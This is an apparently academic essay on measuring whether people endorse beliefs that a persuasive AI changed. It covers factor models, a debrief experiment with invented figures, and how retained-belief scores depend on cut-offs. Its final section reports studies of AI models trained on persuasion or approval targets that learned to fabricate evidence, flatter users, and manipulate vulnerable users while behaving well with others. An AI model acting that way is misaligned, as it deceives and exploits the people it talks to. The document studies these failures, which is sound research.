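The analysis requires several items for each factor, but the draft has three for endorsement of the method and only one, B2, for endorsement of the belief. B1 can't serve as another because someone can firmly endorse a low rating. To have three for each factor in the pilot, researchers could add "I would give my present view as my own if a friend asked" and "I would expect to reach the same view if I thought the question through again".

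They should run the analysis only on people who still hold at least part of the new belief, because for those people, standing by their present view means standing by the new belief. Someone who had gone back to 40 and condemned the flattery would score high on belief, because she stands by her present view, and low on method. Including her would make the two blocks look more separate than they are. The restriction can also make the answers look more independent, because people who hated the method and kept the belief anyway probably had unusually good reasons for it.

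The comparison then takes four steps.

1. Fit a one-factor model, in which a single general impression $G$ drives all six answers. Each answer $x_i$ depends on $G$ with a strength $\lambda_i$, called its loading, plus an error $e_i$:

$$x_i=\lambda_i G+e_i$$

2. Fit a two-factor model, in which $B$ drives the three belief answers and $M$ drives the three method answers. The factors may correlate with each other, and $\varphi$ is that correlation.

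3. Compare the fit. The one-factor model is the special case in which $\varphi=1$. Six items give 21 variances and covariances to explain, and the models use 12 and 13 parameters, so the comparison comes down to whether one extra parameter earns its place.

4. Look at the size of $\varphi$. With a few thousand people, even a correlation of 0.95 would be significantly different from 1, although the two factors would then share 90% of their variance.

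An example shows what the models predict. If every standardised loading is 0.8, two items from the same block should correlate at $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If people form only one impression, an item from the belief block should correlate just as strongly with an item from the method block. If they form two impressions with $\varphi=0.4$, that correlation should be much weaker:

$$0.8\times0.4\times0.8\approx0.26$$

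Van Tol-Geerdink and colleagues ran a factor analysis on their eleven option and outcome items, and the items fell into the two planned groups at both 6 and 12 months after treatment. They had asked about process regret earlier, so this analysis didn't test whether men separated the process from the outcome, the distinction closest to Ruth's.

A good result wouldn't settle the matter for Ruth either. The three method items sit together and use similar words, and people tend to answer neighbouring items alike. Two factors could therefore reflect the questionnaire's layout. Mixing the items in the pilot would reduce this problem, but the pilot would then no longer test the blocks as people will see them. Changing something that should affect only one of the answers would give stronger evidence.

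### Changing one part of the debrief at a time

That calls for an experiment with two kinds of bad news, one about the content of what the AI said and one about its method. A lie would not work because it is bad news about both, so learning that the AI lied should lower both of Ruth's answers whether she has made one judgement or two. The loss of belief can be large. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, an earlier version of their study of AI and conspiracy theories, report that correcting the standard model's false claims lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below where people had started.

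The bad news about content should therefore be an honest mistake. Suppose the AI took advisers' fees from a reputable list that was out of date, and the real fees are twice as high. This weakens the case for advisers, but the AI wasn't dishonest. The bad news about the method should be something like flattery, which gives Ruth a complaint but almost no information about advisers. Compliments on her writing would be better than the original case's praise for her reasoning about money, which has some bearing on whether she needs an adviser.

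It is better to give everyone the same kind of conversation, with the compliments and the outdated fees, and to vary what they learn first in the debrief. If the AI flattered only some people, they might end the conversation with higher ratings, and the groups would then differ before the debrief began. Everyone learns at the start of the debrief that the AI had a hidden goal. A random half also learn that the fees were out of date, and a separately chosen random half learn that the compliments were deliberate, which makes four groups. After the last item, the researchers tell everyone the whole truth. They never say anything false in the debrief, but some people wait a few minutes for the full account, and an ethics committee would have to agree to the delay.

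If people judge the belief and the method separately, the averages might look like these invented ones:

| What people learn before they answer | Belief rating (0 to 100) | Method approval (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal only | 67 | 4.6 |
| Hidden goal and outdated fees | 52 | 4.3 |
| Hidden goal and deliberate compliments | 65 | 2.4 |
| All three | 50 | 2.1 |

Learning about the fees lowers the belief rating by 15 points and method approval by 0.3. Learning about the compliments lowers the belief rating by 2 points and method approval by 2.2. The two scales have different units, so the researchers should divide each change by the standard deviation of the answers on that scale. If the standard deviation is 20 points for the belief and 1.5 for the method, learning about the fees lowers the belief rating by 0.75 standard deviations and method approval by 0.2. Learning about the compliments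 lowers the belief rating by 0.1 standard deviations and method approval by about 1.5.

These numbers could not come from one impression that people report twice. If both answers simply followed a general impression of the episode, any bad news would lower them in the same proportion:

$$\frac{\text{effect of fees on belief}}{\text{effect of fees on method}}=\frac{\text{effect of compliments on belief}}{\text{effect of compliments on method}}$$

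In the example, the left side is 3.75 and the right side is about 0.07. If people had formed only one impression, the two ratios would have been equal apart from chance, even if one piece of news was much worse than the other.

The two dissociations should also appear where researchers expect them. People who keep the belief but condemn the method should be most common in the group that learned only about the hidden goal and the compliments. People who approve of the method but drop the belief should be most common in the group that learned only about the fees. If both kinds of people were equally common in all four groups, their differing answers would look more like careless responses than judgements.

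The small effects are harder to interpret. If the compliments lower the belief rating slightly, that may be spillover, or people may be sensibly allowing for the chance that flattery made them less critical. If the outdated fees lower approval of the method, people may be judging the AI by the result, or they may think that anything giving financial advice should check its figures. Answers to B3 and to a similar open question after M1 would help separate these explanations.

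A statistically nonsignificant result also doesn't show that an effect is absent. Researchers have to decide in advance how large an effect they would still count as negligible, and then show that the actual effect is smaller. Michaelsen and his colleagues had no theory to guide them when they pooled their experiments, so they set the limit at about 0.1 standard deviations, the smallest difference they could reliably detect. With a limit of 0.2, this experiment would need about 860 people, 430 who learned about the compliments before answering and 430 who didn't. That would give the researchers an 80% chance of showing that the compliments have a negligible effect on belief, if the true effect is zero. They can use the same 860 people to test the effect of the fees on method approval, since half of them also learned about the fees.

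## How the same answers count under each view

In a hypothetical example, researchers give the questionnaire to 400 people whose minds an AI has changed. Between 30% and 80% of them endorse the change, depending on which answers count as endorsement.

### How much of the change a person keeps

The researchers have three belief ratings from each person, and can combine them into a retained share:

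$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{after debrief}-\text{before}}{\text{after conversation}-\text{before}}$$

For Ruth, who went from 40 to 70 and then fell back to 58, it is

$$\frac{58-40}{70-40}=0.6$$

A share of 1 means she kept the whole change, and 0 means she is back where she started. The formula also works for someone the AI moved downwards. A person who goes from 40 to 20 and then to 25 has kept 0.75 of the change. The share can also be negative. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the participant who went from 49 to 99 and then to 10 has a retained share of −0.78, because the debrief left that person below the starting point.

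The formula gives unreliable results when the AI barely changed someone's belief, because its denominator is then close to zero. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with a ratio of the same form in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*. They studied 60 people who had given up statins, which lower cholesterol, because of side effects. Participants spent four months on a statin, four on a placebo and four on no tablets, in random order, and rated their symptoms daily. The researchers then calculated what share of the extra symptoms on statins also appeared on the placebo. Calculating it for each person gave 2.2 (95% confidence interval −62.3 to 66.7), while pooling everyone's scores first gave 0.90.

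Ignoring very small shifts, as the questionnaire's scoring rule does, prevents the worst of this but not all of it. Suppose a second person goes from 40 to 47 and then to 33, for a share of −1. The average of that share and Ruth's is −0.2, which suggests that they ended up below where they began. But together they moved 37 points and kept 11, so the pooled share is 0.3. Researchers should pool the points when they want an average. They can still use individual shares to sort people into groups, since an extreme value does no harm when it only matters which side of a cutoff it falls on.

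Studies of how long AI persuasion lasts report the share of the effect that remains across all participants, measured against a control group rather than each person's own starting point. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o about British politics remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4.

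These figures measure how much a belief change fades over time, not whether it persists after a debrief. They also don't show how many people kept their new belief. A pooled share of 0.6 could mean that everyone kept 60% of the change, or that 60% of people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

### Where to draw the line

To fill in the table, the researchers need a cut-off above which a belief counts as kept. For simplicity, the example assumes that all 400 people say they stand by their present view, whatever it is, and that all have a settled opinion of the method. The cut-off alone then determines each person's row. In a real study, some people would still hold the new belief without standing by it, and the researchers would have to report them separately.

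| Cut-off for "kept" | Keep and approve | Keep but condemn | Approve but drop | Drop and condemn | Share who keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 138 | 166 | 42 | 54 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 65% |
| 0.75 | 84 | 96 | 96 | 124 | 45% |

The answers are the same in every row, but *kept but condemned* is about four times as common as *approved but dropped* at the lowest cut-off and equally common at the highest. Ruth, with her share of 0.6, counts as keeping her belief in the first two rows and dropping it in the third, although she firmly stands by 58 throughout.

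I'll use a cut-off of 0.5 from here on, but the choice is arbitrary. Ruth would have kept her belief at 56 and dropped it at 54. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, make the same complaint about medical trials that count a patient as a success above some threshold. A 5% cut-off for weight loss separates patients who lost 4.9% and 5.1%, though they differ little, and groups those who lost 5.1% with those who lost 20%. Cut-offs also waste data. In their example, a trial comparing two group averages needs 526 people per group to detect a small difference reliably, but at least 827 per group if it compares the shares of people above a cut-off.

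They recommend trying several cut-offs and looking at the whole distribution. Costello and colleagues did something similar by plotting, for every possible number of points, the share of people whose belief moved at least that far. Researchers could draw the same curve for the retained share, with one line for people who approve of the method and another for those who condemn it. If they also want a single cut-off, they should choose it before seeing the results. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* warns against picking whichever cut-off gives the most impressive result.

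### Four percentages from one table

With the cut-off at 0.5, the 400 people divide like this:

| | Approve of the method | Condemn the method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the belief | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| Drop the belief | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

There are four simple ways to count endorsement:

| What counts as endorsement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the belief | (120 + 140) / 400 | 65% |
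| Approving of the method | (120 + 60) / 400 | 45% |
| Both | 120 / 400 | 30% |
| Either | (120 + 140 + 60) / 400 | 80% |

The lenient view gives 65% and the strict view gives 30%. The difference comes entirely from the 140 people who kept the belief but condemned the method. A careless survey could produce something close to the other two counts, though hardly anyone would defend them as definitions of endorsement. A firm that asked only about the conversation would get 45%, and one that asked a vague question, which people could answer with whichever part they liked, might get nearer to 80%. A sceptic would accept the arithmetic but deny that any of the four percentages proves endorsement.

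The table also shows whether the two answers go together. Among people who approve of the method, 120 keep the belief and 60 drop it, so the odds of keeping it are 2 to 1. Among people who condemn the method, the odds are 140 to 80, or 1.75 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

$$\frac{120/60}{140/80}=\frac{120\times80}{140\times60}\approx1.14$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the answers were unrelated. If they were, we would expect 117 people in the top left cell, and there are 120. The formula in *Meta-analysis for Epidemiologic Studies on the Relationship between Smoking and Parkinson’s Disease* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.76 to 1.73, so a researcher with this table could not rule out either no connection between the answers or a moderate one.

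### When people copy one answer into the other

Now suppose the table shows what people really think, but a fifth of them don't consider the method separately. They approve of the method if they kept the belief and condemn it if they didn't. This is an extreme form of spillover, but it makes the effect easy to follow.

Copying changes nothing for people whose two answers already agree. Of the 140 who kept the belief and condemned the method, a fifth, or 28, now say that they approve. Of the 60 who approved and dropped the belief, 12 now say that they condemn the method. The table becomes:

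| | Approve of the method | Condemn the method |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the belief | 120 + 28 = 148 | 140 − 28 = 112 |
| Drop the belief | 60 − 12 = 48 | 80 + 12 = 92 |

The dissociations shrink from 200 people to 160, or from 50% to 40%, and the odds ratio more than doubles:

$$\frac{148\times92}{112\times48}\approx2.53$$

For comparison, *Biostatistics* explains the odds ratio with figures on diabetes and cataracts that give a ratio of about 2.3. Careless answers from a fifth of people are therefore enough to make two nearly unrelated judgements look as closely linked as diabetes is to cataracts, a known complication.

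Spillover can also go the other way. If a fifth of people let their opinion of the method decide their answer about the belief, the dissociations shrink by the same amount, but the percentages change differently:

| What counts as endorsement | No spillover | Belief copied into method | Method copied into belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the belief | 65% | 65% | 61% |
| Approving of the method | 45% | 49% | 45% |
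| Both | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Either | 80% | 77% | 73% |

Either kind of spillover makes the strict count too high, because it gives some people a second favourable answer that they would not have given on reflection. A researcher who knew that a fifth of people had copied an answer could restore the number of dissociations to 200 by dividing 160 by 0.8. But the researcher can't work out that fraction from the table, because the same 148, 112, 48 and 92 could come from 400 careful people whose views of the belief and the method really are connected. Distinguishing spillover from a real connection takes an experiment that changes one part of the debrief at a time.

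### Why the full table should come first

Readers can calculate all four percentages from the table, but they can't reconstruct the table from the percentages. If they had only the 65% and the 45%, the share who did both could be anywhere from 10% to 45%.

The choice of score can also decide which of two AIs looks better. Suppose a second AI changes the minds of another 400 people, with these results:

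| | Keep and approve | Keep but condemn | Approve but drop | Drop and condemn | Keep the belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 120 | 140 | 60 | 80 | 65% | 30% |
| Second AI | 180 | 20 | 60 | 140 | 50% | 45% |

The first AI has the higher endorsement rate under the lenient view and the second has it under the strict view, so a firm selling either one could truthfully claim the higher rate. The table shows that many people keep the belief they got from the first AI but resent how they got it, while most people who dislike the second AI's method also give up the belief.

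A study can easily fail to collect the answers needed to fill in the table. Smith and colleagues tested their warning interface with 488 people and found that it reduced the AI's effect on participants' beliefs by 78%. After revealing the AI's hidden aim, they asked participants to rate its advice again, but not the belief. They also used a single question to ask whether the revelation had changed participants' opinion of the agent "and/or" its information. These choices were reasonable for a study of live warnings, but they leave no way to count the people who kept a belief and condemned the method.

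Researchers should report the four cells, the cut-off and the number of people they left out, such as those with no settled view and those who withdrew their data. Readers can then calculate whichever score they prefer.

### What each score would reward

A score matters more once developers train an AI to raise it. No published study appears to have trained an AI on people's answers after a debrief, so what follows is mostly reasoning, with evidence from experiments on similar training targets.

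**Keeping the belief.** This target would favour beliefs that last. Good arguments that Ruth can check for herself should do well, but so should claims that nobody can check. The AI might also get her to tell her sister about her new view, which would make it embarrassing to change back.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested a simpler target, belief change during the conversation. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and rewarded them for making a simulated juror more confident of guilt. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check for fabricated claims. When the juror was hard to persuade, these rose from about one per case to more than six.

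A debrief that exposes fabrications should weaken this incentive. After the correction that Costello and colleagues used, people believed the conspiracy theories less than they had at the start, so lying would have reduced the reward of an AI trained on the final rating. Such an AI would gain most from whatever the debrief missed, such as selective but true statements.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, provide some evidence that later judgements make a better target. They trained shopping chatbots on simulated customers' ratings. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after customers found out whether the product met their needs. When real people tried both, they rated the first chatbot 3.74 out of 5 at the time but 2.65 once they knew the outcome. Their rating of the second went from 3.69 to 3.71. Buyers regretted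 64% of purchases with the first and 23% with the second. But no debrief can settle whether an adviser is worth the money in the way it can settle whether a television has the right resolution.

Another weakness of the retained share as a target is that an AI rewarded for it would do best with small, safe changes. Permanently moving someone from 40 to 50 earns a 1, while Ruth's larger lasting change, from 40 to 58, earns only 0.6.

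**Approving of the method.** This target would favour pleasant conversations. The AI could avoid contradicting Ruth, or leave alone anyone likely to object. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training on a learned measure of human preference makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often if such agreement is already overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that even rewarding courtesy or supportiveness can have this effect when the scoring rules count validating users, and correcting them less, as signs of those qualities.

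The results can also be silly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions from users. The most strongly trained model said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions, presumably because users had been warmest when they were leaving.

**Both.** An AI would now need to produce beliefs that last and conversations that people don't resent. That rules out bullying Ruth into a lasting belief, or charming her without convincing her. But the AI could still flatter her and persuade her that flattery is harmless, which would produce both answers. It might also learn who is easiest to treat this way. When Williams and Carroll trained models on simulated users' approval, the models learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

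Accepting *either* endorsement as enough would be worse, because the AI could get one by pleasing people it hadn't convinced, or by wearing people down until they accepted the belief, even if they disliked how it did so.

Wei and colleagues tried something close to rewarding both. They kept the reward for changing the juror's belief but subtracted a penalty for each kind of misconduct, such as inventing evidence or pressing the juror to agree. Misconduct fell by more than half, though the models became much less persuasive than those trained on belief change alone. The penalties came from a separate model that audited the arguments and did not depend on the juror's approval. An auditor with the transcript and the AI's instructions can therefore still penalise flattery that Ruth has learned to excuse.
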